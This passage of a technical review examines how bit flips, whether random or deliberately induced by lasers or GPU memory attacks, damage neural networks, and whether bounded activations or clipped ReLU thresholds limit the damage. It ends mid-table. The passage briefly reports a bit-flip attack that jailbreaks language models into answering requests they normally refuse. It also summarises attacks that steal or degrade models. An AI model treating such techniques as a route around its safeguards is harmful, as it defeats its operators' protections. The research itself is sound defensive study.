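The idea that ReLU helps an attacker predates this study. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, proposed two attacks and tested them in simulation. One of them, the single bias attack, changes one bias in the output layer or a hidden layer. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, report that the hidden-layer version works only in networks with ReLU and requires a large change to the bias.

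In a hidden layer, a bounded function caps the effect of a changed bias, just as it does for a corrupted weight. In the output layer, however, a bias adds directly to the score of one class. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that an attacker can raise the bias for the class they want the network to choose. Bounded functions in the hidden layers have no effect on this version of the attack.

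The second method of Liu and colleagues, the gradient descent attack, uses the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight to choose which weights to change. According to Dumont and colleagues, it needs hundreds of faults for a typical ResNet on CIFAR-10. With the change spread over that many weights, no single activation has to become extreme, so a ceiling on activations would help little.

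Other attackers disturb the calculation of the activation function instead of its inputs. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, aimed a laser at a small microcontroller while it ran a network with one hidden layer, which made the chip skip an instruction. The effect depended on the function. If y is the correct output of the neuron, the faulty output was:

| Activation function | Faulty output |
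|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 - y |
| Tanh | -y |

For sigmoid and tanh, the chip skipped the instruction that reverses the sign of the input, so it calculated f(-x) instead of f(x). For softmax, it produced either no output or invalid values.

All these faulty outputs lie within the normal range of their function, so the bound does not stop them. The sigmoid and tanh were easier to attack than ReLU. Breier and colleagues simulated the same faults in the last hidden layer of digit classifiers. To cause misclassification more than half the time, they had to disturb about half of the layer's neurons with the sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters with ReLU. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 adds nothing to the next layer, while a tanh neuron with the wrong sign pushes the result toward the wrong answer.

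They also give an example in which flipping one middle exponent bit in the output layer raises a class score from 2.43 to 622.08, which would be enough to make softmax choose that class.

Lasers can also corrupt stored parameters as a chip reads them. On a 32-bit microcontroller, Dumont and colleagues could change any chosen bit of a word from 0 to 1 as it was read from flash memory. They could not change bits from 1 to 0, but for floating-point weights the harmful flips are those from 0 to 1.

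*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to steal a network. The attacker flips the sign of one product or bias in the last layer, then works out the parameter's value by comparing the output probabilities before and after the flip. In tests on networks with 64-bit numbers, the recovered values were accurate to within 10^-13. Bounded activation functions would not prevent this attack, because it takes place after the last hidden activation and a sign flip leaves the size of a number unchanged.

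### Chosen flips in quantised networks

Hong and colleagues tested low-precision numbers as an alternative to bounded functions. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, 49.0% of the 32-bit floating-point parameters were vulnerable. Converting them to 8-bit integers left none vulnerable and reduced accuracy only from 99.24% to 99.03%.

They also tried a binarised version, in which most weights can only be -1 or 1. It reached 98.39% accuracy, and 623 of its parameters (1.0%) were vulnerable. Of these, 150 were in the first convolutional layer, which the team had not binarised, and 420 were in the last layer. Those 420 are half of the last layer's 840 weights. Half is the usual vulnerable share for floating-point weights, which suggests that the last layer was not binarised either.

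The 8-bit result means that no single flip removed more than a tenth of the accuracy on digits. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical proof instead of trial and error. It checks whether an attacker who flips up to four bits in one parameter of a digit classifier could change the answer for a given image. The classifiers have weights and biases of four or eight bits, and in some cases the attacker can also make small changes to the pixels.

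Their method has two stages. The first calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output the attacked network could produce. If the correct class scores highest throughout that range, the network is provably safe for that image. The range also includes outputs the network can't produce, so failing this stage doesn't prove the network is unsafe. The second stage settles the remaining cases by exact search, but only for ReLU, because the search can only approximate curved functions.

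The table gives the results for three networks that differ only in their activation function, each with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and 360 cases to check.

| Function | Proved safe, first stage | Proved safe, second stage | Successful attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 302 | 14 | 10 | 34 |
| Sigmoid | 347 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Tanh | 311 | not run | not run | 49 |

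The sigmoid did best in the first stage, but this does not establish that it is safer. If all 34 undecided ReLU cases are safe, ReLU has 350 safe cases to the sigmoid's 347, with 13 sigmoid cases still undecided. Pixel changes account for nearly all the difference. With the pixels unchanged, Zhang and colleagues proved 239 of 240 cases safe in the first stage for two ReLU networks, including the one in the table. When every parameter is a short integer and the attacker can change only one, ReLU is already almost completely safe, so a bounded function can add very little protection.

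Attackers who can flip several bits do much better. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced a search that uses the gradients of the network's error to rank the bits in each layer, compares the best candidates across layers, flips the most damaging one and repeats. Dumont and colleagues report that 13 flips chosen in this way, out of 93 million bits, reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The damage came from the combination of flips, since none of them could create a huge number on its own.

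Binary weights do not rule out such attacks either. In *T-BFA* (2020), an attack meant to get images assigned to a particular wrong class succeeded with 36 flips against a binary-weight network on CIFAR-10. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* cites a result more favourable to the defender, in which binarising the weights of a ResNet-20 raised the average number of flips that the 2019 search needed from 28 to 541. The two attacks have different goals, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

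### Range limits under direct attack

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* also directly tests bounded activations against deliberate flips in quantised networks. The attack, CoarseHammer, targets the 32-bit biases that common software keeps in "8-bit" networks. Random flips usually miss these biases because they hold only 0.2% to 9.7% of the bits in the six convolutional networks tested. A random flip in one of ResNet18's 32-bit values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a flip in its 8-bit values.

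The attacker needs to know the network's structure, but not its parameter values or any test images. Flipping bit k of an integer bias changes it by 2^k steps whatever its value, so almost any sequence of flips in the biases eventually works. In simulation, up to 32 flips reduced each of the six networks' accuracy to that of guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. Storing the weights with six or four bits instead of eight did not help, because the biases stayed at 32 bits. On a real server, every network's median accuracy ended within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

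These networks already had limited activations, because integer-only inference clips every layer's output to an 8-bit range that the software has fitted to sample inputs. This gives much the same protection as ReLU-A. When the researchers added Ranger, the range-limiting method of Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, and repeated the attack with the same flips, the success rate did not change for any network. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were identical to the ends of the existing range, so Ranger clipped nothing more there.

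Stricter limits did a little better. The researchers gave each channel its own limits and applied them to the output of every operation, including the final scores. This reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% of runs to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five networks. When a channel is stuck at its limit, tightening that limit does not restore the lost information. The test did not include networks with sigmoid or tanh, which might respond differently if they had learned to rely less on any one channel.

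This result also means that the earlier success with 8-bit numbers does not carry over to ordinary deployed networks that keep 32-bit biases. Hong and colleagues converted the parameters in all layers to 8-bit integers, and Zhang and colleagues also used 8-bit biases. Most published defences protect only the weights, but the vulnerable values take up so little memory that storing extra copies would add little overhead.

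### Language models and GPU memory

CoarseHammer also worked on four language models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. It targeted some biases and the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale values between the main layers. The software keeps all of these in higher precision. Up to 64 flips reduced the models to guessing on a multiple-choice test in at least 81.5% of runs. The attack needed more flips than on most of the image networks because these values are floating-point numbers, and flips in the mantissa have little effect. The researchers did not test range limits on the language models.

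Nonsense answers are noticeable, but a deliberate attack can have subtler effects. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* lists a 2024 attack that uses at most 25 chosen bit flips to jailbreak language models, making them answer requests they would normally refuse. For the attack to be useful, the model must still produce fluent text, so its activations may look quite normal.

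Attackers can now cause far more bit flips than before. On the same GPU model, the 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues caused about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as their 2025 attack. A defence shown to work only against a single flip therefore covers less of the threat than it used to.

Since the first GPU attack, three research groups have used bit flips in GPU memory to gain control of the whole computer, and Lin and colleagues did so even with error correction switched on. An attacker with that much control can replace the network's parameters or its answers without going through an activation function.

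## Sigmoid and hard sigmoid in a road-scene segmentation network

Large classifiers trained with ReLU lost much of their accuracy when Hong and colleagues replaced it with ReLU6. Choosing the bounded function before training avoids this mismatch. In *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe tested this choice on a network for autonomous driving. They trained separate versions with ReLU, the sigmoid and the hard sigmoid, flipped single bits in each, and ran all three on a small embedded board. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues published fuller figures from the same line of work in 2025.

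The team tried bounded functions because, unlike redundancy, changing the activation function takes no extra memory. They also measured how the change affects accuracy, model size, speed and energy use.

### The network and its three versions

The network is a U-Net, a common design for segmentation. Its encoder reduces the image's resolution over five levels while extracting features, and its decoder restores the resolution. Skip connections carry the results of each encoder level to the matching decoder level. Each level has two convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and an activation function. The last layer gives every pixel six scores, one per class, and has no bounded function after it. The network has 31.14 million parameters and needs 34.6 billion operations per image.

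The images come from HSI-Drive, a collection of real driving scenes. According to *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the camera records 25 bands of red and near-infrared light in a single shot, while an ordinary camera records three colours. The network labels each pixel as road, road marking, vegetation, sky or other.

The same team had already studied the ReLU version in detail in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024). They found that the deepest layers, at the bottom of the U, contribute almost nothing to the output even though they hold most of the parameters, but that shallower networks trained considerably worse. The sensitive parts are the first encoder layers and the last decoder layers, which the skip connections link directly.

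### Choosing the number of flips

Flipping every bit of 31 million 32-bit parameters would take about a billion runs. The researchers instead divided the parameters into sets, such as the weights of one layer or its biases, and drew a random sample from each. A formula gives the sample size:

n = N / (1 + e² · (N - 1) / (t² · p · (1 - p)))

N is the number of possible faults in the set (the number of parameters times the bits in each), e is the margin of error, t is a constant that depends on the desired confidence, and p is the share of faults expected to cause a failure. The formula follows from the usual margin of error for a proportion in a random sample, t · √(p(1 - p)/n), with a correction for samples that cover much of the set.

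The team wanted 95% confidence (t = 1.96) that each result was within 2.5 percentage points (e = 0.025) of the true value. They did not know p, so they set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. As the set grows, n approaches 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025², or about 1,537, so 1,550 flips are enough for a set of any size. The six biases of the final layer have only 192 bits in total and would need 171 flips.

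In the ReLU study, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues made 155,000 bit flips, in 100 sets of 1,550, and measured the effect on ten test images chosen to cover different driving conditions. After a first round over all 32 bits, they limited the main experiment to the 12 highest bits because flips in the lower ones had little effect.

Leveugle and colleagues introduced this way of choosing the sample in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), because earlier experiments had picked faults at random without stating how confident readers could be in the results. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023), Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues point out that the formula assumes every fault in the set is equally likely to cause a failure, which is clearly false when the set mixes exponent and mantissa bits. A sample drawn for a whole layer can therefore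 describe that layer, but not one bit position within it. To compare bits, Ruospo and colleagues draw a full sample for each bit of each layer. For a small classifier, at a stricter margin of 1% and 99% confidence, this raised the number of faults from 307,650 to 4.9 million.

The objection applies to some of the road-scene results. If 1,550 flips are spread evenly over 12 bits, each bit gets about 129, and the margin of error for one bit in one set grows to almost nine percentage points. Averages over many sets are much more reliable.

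A larger sample of flips also doesn't reduce chance differences between training runs. Neither paper on activation functions reports training any version more than once. The 2024 paper gives the "best" accuracy for each function without explaining what it was chosen from. Small differences between the sigmoid and the hard sigmoid could therefore come from the random starting weights.

### Average damage at each stage

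The team measured damage on the full network, on a pruned version (with the least useful filters removed), and on the pruned version after converting it to integers. The table shows the average share of pixels whose class changed after one bit flip.

| Stage | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, FP32 | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Pruned, FP32 | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Pruned and quantised | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |

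The sigmoid and hard sigmoid both did better than ReLU every time. In the full network, the sigmoid reduced the average damage by 39% and the hard sigmoid by 45%. In the pruned and quantised network, the sigmoid reduced it by 82% and the hard sigmoid by 68%. Because their ranking reversed, these results are a weak basis for preferring either.

These figures are averages over parameter sets and bit positions, so a set of six biases counts as much as a set of a million weights. The floating-point averages also seem to cover only the nine sign and exponent bits that the researchers plot. If so, a flip in a random one of the 32 bits would do, on average, a little over a quarter of the damage shown, or about 1.2% for the full ReLU network.

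Most combinations of set and bit are harmless in the full ReLU network, but a few ruin the image, so the standard deviation of the damage is 16.91 points, four times the mean. The bounded versions have standard deviations of 10.54 and 9.57 points.

The 2025 paper's final comparison of the quantised models gives different figures: 28.23% for ReLU, 7.79% for the sigmoid and 10.93% for the hard sigmoid. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues averaged only the nonzero error rates, so these figures measure how severe the damage is where flips cause errors. Dividing the ordinary mean by this one gives the share of combinations of set and bit where that happens, about 2.7% for ReLU, 1.8% for the sigmoid and 2.2% for the hard sigmoid. The sigmoid's advantage therefore comes mainly from milder damage and only partly from fewer vulnerable combinations. Reading 28.23% as the chance that a flip causes an error,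 or as the average harm from a flip, would exaggerate the danger by a factor of 37.

### NaN gets through

The top exponent bit causes most of the damage in the floating-point models. Flipping it in a number between 1 and 2 gives NaN, which no activation function in this comparison can remove. The researchers therefore compared the damage from top-bit flips with the share of parameters between 1 and 2. The first two rows below are averages over the parameter sets of the full network, and the last row is their difference.

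| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed by a top-bit flip | 35.45% | 17.85% | 15.02% |
| Parameters between 1 and 2 in size | 8.12% | 14.48% | 11.42% |
| Difference | 27.33 points | 3.37 points | 3.60 points |

If every NaN spoils the whole image, the difference is the damage from infinities and from huge but valid numbers. The bounded functions removed almost seven eighths of this damage but could not limit the damage from NaNs. Their networks also happened to have more parameters in the risky range, so NaNs caused most of the remaining damage. This breakdown is better evidence for the mechanism than the overall averages, which mix errors that a bound can limit with errors that it can't.

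Most of the risky parameters belong to batch normalisation. For a convolutional sum s, this step calculates

γ · (s - μ) / √v + β

where μ and v are the mean and variance of such sums during training, and γ and β are learned. In the full ReLU network, every γ lies between 0.1 and 2, and many are close to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit of a γ of 0.8 gives 2.7 × 10^38. Dividing by √v, which is usually much smaller than 1, then tends to push the result to infinity. A sigmoid turns this into 0 or 1, while ReLU passes positive infinity on. A γ of 1.2 becomes NaN in all three networks. Each layer has only a few dozen to a few hundred such parameters, so random flips seldom hit them.

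NaNs are also why the deepest layers are not entirely safe. The weights there are so small that even a very large error usually fades before reaching the output, but a NaN persists. In the middle layers of the bounded networks, almost every error came from a parameter between 1 and 2.

One remedy is to merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution after training, which leaves no separate γ to corrupt. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues did this to the ReLU network, the errors in the deepest layers disappeared, but errors from convolution biases increased because merging rescales the biases. In the first layer, none of the 32 biases had a magnitude above 1 before merging, and 17 did afterwards. Eight of those had magnitudes between 1 and 2, where a bit flip can produce NaN.

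Bounding the activations also lets moderate errors through. A bias of 0.1066 has the stored exponent 01111011, and flipping the second zero multiplies the bias by 16, to about 1.7. A bound is unlikely to catch a value of this size, but the error can matter in a layer whose normal values are small. In the first convolutional layer of the sigmoid network, one such flip would have moved any of nine of the 32 biases to a value between 1 and 2.

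Judging by the averages, the bounded networks may have been damaged slightly more by flips outside the top exponent bit. If the overall means cover nine bits, flips in the other eight caused average damage of about 0.3% with ReLU, 0.6% with the sigmoid and 0.7% with the hard sigmoid. The papers do not report this comparison, but it fits the earlier point that a shallow slope protects against small errors only if the weights stay small too.

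### Six biases in the final layer

The bounded networks did clearly worse than the ReLU network when bits flipped in the final layer. Flipping the top exponent bit of one of that layer's six biases changed 34% of pixels on average with ReLU, 70% with the sigmoid and 53% with the hard sigmoid. The difference is due to the signs of the biases.

| Class | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
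| 0 | -0.85 | -7.83 | -7.24 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | -0.03 | 0.09 | -0.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 4 | -0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

If a bit flip makes a positive bias enormous, the network assigns every pixel to that bias's class, so all pixels normally assigned to other classes change. In the ReLU network, class 1 normally covers 44.9% of pixels, so such a flip in its bias changes the other 55.1%. If a flip makes a negative bias enormous, the network never predicts that bias's class, and only the pixels normally assigned to it change. For class 2 in the ReLU network, that is 4.4% of pixels. Such a flip therefore does more harm in a positive bias than in a negative one, unless the class already covers more than half the image.

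The expected damage is the average over the six biases. For ReLU this gives

(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) / 6 = 37.29%

which is close to the measured 34%. The zero is for class 0, which the network never predicts on these images.

In the sigmoid network, all five classes it predicts have positive biases. These classes together cover the whole image, so the five changes must add up to 500% - 100% = 400%, and the average over six biases is 66.7% regardless of the images. The hard sigmoid network has four positive biases among these classes and an expected damage of 51.57%.

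The bias of class 0 does not quite fit this account in the two bounded networks. Its value is -7.83, which is large enough in magnitude that the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping that bit shrinks the bias almost to zero. This removes a large penalty from a class that the network normally never predicts, and might lead the network to assign it some pixels. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues count this bias as harmless and attribute the small gaps between expected and measured damage to uneven sampling, which could well be enough to explain them.

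This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the sigmoid, because no activation function follows these biases. Only one network was trained with each function, so we can't tell whether sigmoid networks tend to learn positive final biases or this one just happened to. Random faults would rarely cause the failure, since they would hit the top exponent bit of one of the six biases about once in 166 million flips, but an attacker who can choose the bit could cause it deliberately. Keeping two spare copies of all six biases would take 48 bytes.

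### Pruning and quantisation

To fit the network on an embedded board, the researchers removed filters in two rounds. In each round, they tried removing between 0% and 90% of the filters from one layer at a time, to find which layers could lose filters without much harm to accuracy. They then pruned all the layers accordingly and trained the network further to recover its accuracy. They accepted a loss of up to 1.5 points on each of their two accuracy measures.

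ReLU allowed much heavier pruning. Its network shrank to 0.32 million parameters, about 1% of the original. The sigmoid network kept 1.38 million and the hard sigmoid network 1.47 million. The number of operations fell by 75% with ReLU, 52% with the sigmoid and 70% with the hard sigmoid. (The sigmoid network ended up with fewer parameters than the hard sigmoid network because more of its cuts fell on the deep layers, where most of the parameters are.)

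The papers don't explain why pruning worked so well with ReLU. One possible reason is that an inactive ReLU filter outputs exactly 0, so removing it doesn't affect later layers, while an inactive sigmoid filter still outputs a nonzero value that later layers were trained to use.

Pruning increased the damage from each flip, because a flip in a smaller network is less likely to land on a parameter that hardly matters. Mean damage per flip rose by 46% for both ReLU and the hard sigmoid, and by 13% for the sigmoid network, which was pruned less heavily. But a smaller network occupies less memory, so fewer particles hit it. Multiplying the mean damage by the number of parameters roughly estimates the combined effect. The product has no meaningful units, so only comparisons within a row are useful.

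| Mean damage × parameters left | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned, FP32 | 19,700 | 39,600 | 49,400 |
| Pruned and quantised | 2,400 | 1,900 | 3,500 |

The advantage of the bounded functions over ReLU largely disappears once the calculation includes the size of the networks. In floating point, the ReLU network is the safest of the three, with about half the sigmoid network's risk. After quantisation, the sigmoid network is the safest, but only by about a fifth, and the hard sigmoid network is the least safe.

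The calculation is crude because it does not weight the means by parameter count. A correct one would multiply the damage in each set by the number of bits in that set and add the results. This matters especially for the quantised networks, where nearly all the harmful flips are in the 32-bit biases and the 8-bit weights are almost immune. For those networks, the number of biases left would be a better guide than the number of parameters.

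ReLU's smaller size would also leave room for other protection. Three copies of its pruned parameters total 0.96 million numbers, fewer than one copy of either bounded network. Comparing the copies would take time, but a majority vote could correct any single flip, including those that cause NaN or hit the final biases. For the quantised ReLU network, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest copying only the biases, which would need even less memory.

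They also tested the quantised ReLU network with between 1 and 2,000 random flips at once, with 150 repetitions for each number of flips. The unpruned network withstood a given number of flips much better than the pruned one, but it has about 100 times as many parameters that can be hit. For a typical chip at ground level, they estimate five flips an hour in the unpruned network and 0.05 in the pruned one, based on a rate of 20 FIT per megabit. A FIT is one failure per billion hours, so the figures should be five and 0.05 flips per million hours. The correction doesn't change the ratio between the two networks. At the corrected rate, the unpruned network would have one flip in about 24 years of continuous use.

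Bacellar and colleagues view removing parameters more favourably. In their tests, networks with at least 90% of their weights removed tolerated bit flips better than dense networks of the same total storage size. However, their networks had a single hidden layer, and they removed individual weights, whereas the road-scene team removed whole filters.

### Accuracy, training time and hardware

The road-scene team measured accuracy as intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Global IoU covers all pixels, and weighted IoU gives rare classes more influence. The team measured the final networks' accuracy, speed and power on an AMD-Xilinx KV260 board.

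| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training data | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Global IoU, full network | 94.71% | 93.32% | 92.02% |
| Weighted IoU, full network | 88.54% | 84.75% | 82.69% |
| Global IoU, final network | 94.47% | 90.67% | 91.80% |
| Weighted IoU, final network | 88.37% | 80.96% | 80.72% |
| Images per second | 22.68 | 0.59 | 19.83 |
| Power | 6.62 W | 5.74 W | 6.90 W |
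| Energy per image | 0.29 J | 9.73 J | 0.35 J |

The bounded networks needed five times as many passes through the training data and were still less accurate. They did train successfully, even though they had more than 20 convolutional layers and vanishing gradients might have prevented it. Batch normalisation probably helped by keeping most inputs to the activation function in the steep middle part of its curve.

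The loss of accuracy was small for road pixels and larger for other classes. In the final networks, the IoU for road was 97.72% with ReLU, 96.01% with the sigmoid and 96.74% with the hard sigmoid. For sky, it fell from 92.45% with ReLU to 82.82% with the sigmoid and 82.05% with the hard sigmoid, and for the "other" class from 77.38% to 65.73% and 69.95% respectively. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues consider the full networks' results satisfactory for such an unbalanced dataset.

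The damage figures do not include this loss of accuracy, because they compare each network with its own fault-free output. A pixel that the sigmoid network labels wrongly both before and after a flip counts as undamaged. The accuracy loss affects every image, but the protection helps only when a flip occurs. For a car on the ground, at the flip rate estimated above, the protection is not worth the loss if accuracy matters at all. The trade-off looks better in orbit or with low-voltage memory, where flips are far more frequent.

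Quantisation harmed the sigmoid network more than the networks using the other two functions. Before quantising, developers often use cross-layer equalisation, which rescales the weights of neighbouring layers to fit the integer range better. The team says this requires an activation function made of straight segments, such as ReLU or the hard sigmoid. The sigmoid network lost a lot of accuracy when quantised, and further training recovered only part of it.

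The sigmoid is very slow on this chip because the board's accelerator cannot compute a curved function, so every activation runs on an ordinary processor core. Processing one image takes about 1.7 seconds, compared with 44 milliseconds with ReLU. The sigmoid network draws the least power but runs for so long that it uses over 30 times as much energy per image as the ReLU network. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues expect the sigmoid to be usable on hardware that supports it directly.

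The hard sigmoid runs on the accelerator and was only 13% slower than ReLU. Its pruned network needs 23% more operations per image than ReLU's, so the function itself appears to add almost no time. The team calls the hard sigmoid a viable compromise between robustness and performance.

The fault simulations and the board measurements used slightly different integer versions of the network. The simulated version stores biases in 32 bits, while the version on the board stores them in 8. Their global IoU differs by less than 0.08 points. But most of the damage in the quantised networks came from the high bits of the 32-bit biases, so the simulated error rates may not apply to the network on the board.

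### A test with many flips at once

Bacellar and colleagues also compared activation functions, using much smaller networks and giving every bit the same chance of flipping. Their basic network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and 32-bit floating-point parameters. They tested it on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, spoken keywords and sounds from faulty machines, and ran about 100 rounds of random bit flips at each flip rate.

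ReLU failed at the lowest fault rates. Sigmoid and tanh tolerated higher rates, and step functions, which output one of only two values, tolerated the highest. The basic ReLU network collapsed at a rate of around 10^-5, which for a digit classifier of this size is about 65 flips, two of which would be in top exponent bits. The agreement with the road-scene study is useful because the tasks, the networks and the number of flips all differ.

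They explain the order with a sigmoid of adjustable steepness, sigmoid(x/τ). When τ is large, the curve is shallow and reduces small errors by a factor of 4τ. As τ approaches zero, the function becomes a step, and an error has no effect unless it changes the sign of the neuron's sum, in which case the output changes by the function's full range. A steep function therefore protects well only if most sums are far from zero. It is also hard to train, because its slope is nearly zero almost everywhere.

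Neither team tested a capped ReLU, such as ReLU6 or the ReLUMax function that other researchers tested on segmentation. A capped ReLU might have removed most of the same huge errors from the U-Net without the slow training and loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues' digit classifier was as accurate with ReLU6 as with ReLU, and the board's accelerator could probably handle a capped ReLU because it is made of straight segments.

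## Adding a cut-off to ReLU in trained networks

Choosing a bounded function before training cost the road-scene networks accuracy and training time. Developers who already have a good ReLU network can instead leave its weights alone and change only how it treats activations that look too large to be genuine. The new function is

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

where T is the threshold. Up to T it is identical to ReLU, so the network needs no retraining as long as T lies above nearly everything it normally produces. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, used this function to protect networks against faults in the memory that holds the weights, including permanent faults, which reloading the parameters doesn't repair. They set out-of-range values to 0 instead of T, a choice on which later studies disagree.

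Hong and colleagues set the ceiling of their ReLU-A function at the largest activation seen in each layer. Hoang and colleagues found that a lower threshold protects better and proposed a way to search for it.

### Searching for the threshold

The method first runs the trained network without faults on sample images and records the largest activation in each layer. It then replaces every ReLU with the function above, using the layer's recorded maximum as the initial T. Finally, it searches for a better T in each layer, using fault injection to compare candidates.

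A threshold that works well at one fault rate may not be the best at another. Hoang and colleagues therefore measure accuracy at several fault rates and score each candidate threshold by the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. To search for the best threshold, they divide the interval between 0 and the recorded maximum, score the candidates, keep the part around the best one and divide that part again.

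This example of one round uses invented numbers. The largest recorded activation is 8, and the search tries four thresholds at three equally spaced fault rates. The score is the area under the curve divided by its width. Because the rates are equally spaced, the middle one counts twice as much as each of the others.

| Threshold | Accuracy, low rate | Accuracy, middle rate | Accuracy, high rate | Score |
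|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72% | 50% | 20% | 48.0 |
| 6 | 72% | 58% | 28% | 54.0 |
| 4 | 71% | 64% | 38% | 59.3 |
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 33% | 47.0 |

The best score is at 4, so the next round would search between 2 and 6. If each accuracy in the table were averaged over 50 runs with different random flips, this round would take 600 runs for one layer.

The best threshold T is below the recorded maximum because that maximum is the most extreme value from many neurons and images, and most normal activations are far smaller. Lowering T a little therefore removes more faulty values while affecting few correct ones. It also reduces the largest error that can get through, since a faulty value just below T passes unchanged. If T is too low, the function sets the neurons' strongest correct activations to 0. Losing these reduces accuracy even without faults, as in the last row of the table.

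How much a lower threshold helps depends on the number format. In FP32, a single flip rarely causes an error of moderate size, and almost any threshold catches the very large ones. In a 32-bit fixed-point format with 15 integer bits, flipping one of those bits changes the weight by a power of two between 1 and 16,384. Many of the resulting errors are moderate, and halving the threshold catches errors from roughly one more bit position. Hoang and colleagues do not state which format they used, but the two main studies that followed used this fixed-point format.

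### Accuracy with one threshold per layer

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. Their AlexNet was 72.8% accurate without faults. At a fault rate of 5 × 10^-7, its accuracy averaged 51.16% without protection and 69.36% with it, a gain of 18.2 percentage points. For VGG-16, the average gain was 68.92 points at 10^-5, a rate 20 times as high.

These averages can include individual runs with very low accuracy. If every run had left AlexNet either undamaged or guessing among the ten classes, with 10% accuracy, the averages would mean that faults ruined about 34% of the unprotected runs and 5% of the protected ones. This is a rough estimate, because many real runs fall somewhere in between. But a car or satellite carries one network with one particular set of faults, and a good average doesn't help if that set greatly reduces accuracy.

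### A threshold for every neuron

A single threshold per layer limits every neuron in the layer to the same maximum output. In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) lowered this threshold in the second layer of VGG16 while flipping bits in the first two layers at a rate of 10^-5. Accuracy under faults rose until the threshold began to harm fault-free accuracy, but a large gap remained between accuracy with and without faults. They then recorded each neuron's maximum output and found that these maxima varied widely.

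Ghavami and colleagues gave each neuron i its own threshold, λ_i, because neurons can have different normal maximums. Suppose one neuron's output never exceeds 1 in normal use and another's reaches 9. With a shared threshold of 9, a fault can raise the first neuron's output to nine times its normal maximum. Lowering the threshold to 4 protects the first neuron better but sets the second neuron's output to zero whenever it exceeds 4.

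Giving each neuron its own threshold requires many thresholds, because each position in each output map of a convolutional layer counts as a neuron. VGG16's second layer produces 64 maps of 32 × 32 values from a CIFAR image, so it needs 65,536 thresholds, more than its 36,928 weights and biases. Finding each threshold by fault injection would take far too long, so the team trained them instead.

The original cut-off isn't suitable for training. A slight change to the threshold leaves the output the same for almost every input, so the slope that training follows is zero. Ghavami and colleagues replaced the sudden drop with a smooth one:

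f(x) = max(0, x / (1 + e^(k(x - λ))))

A positive constant k sets how steep the drop is. With λ = 4 and k = 10, an input of 3 gives almost exactly 3, an input of 4 gives 2, and an input of 5 gives 0.0002. With k = 2, the same inputs give 2.64, 2 and 0.60, so a shallow drop also distorts normal activations near the threshold.

The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts the fraction from x. With a positive k, this would block values below the threshold and let larger ones through. The formula behaves as the paper describes only if k is negative.

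The smooth version also fails on infinite floating-point inputs. Its formula divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN, whereas the original cut-off returns 0. The problem did not arise in the team's tests because they used fixed-point numbers, which cannot be infinite. In an FP32 network, developers could train with the smooth version and then switch to the original cut-off.

Training has two stages. The first is ordinary training with ReLU. In the second, the weights and biases stay fixed, each threshold starts at its neuron's largest activation on the training images, and only the thresholds change. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

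ordinary loss + (ζ / N) · Σ λ_i²

where N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the strength of the penalty on large thresholds. The penalty pulls every threshold down, while the ordinary loss pushes back once a threshold starts removing useful activations. The aim is to find the smallest thresholds that keep the loss of fault-free accuracy within a chosen limit.

This stage involves no bit flips, so it is much quicker than the search by Hoang and colleagues. The drawback is that it minimises the thresholds without measuring accuracy under faults.

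### How much the extra thresholds help

Ghavami and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights, biases and thresholds, all stored in the fixed-point format described above. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a fault rate of 3 × 10^-6.

| Network | No faults | One threshold per neuron (FitAct) | One threshold per layer (FT-ClipAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
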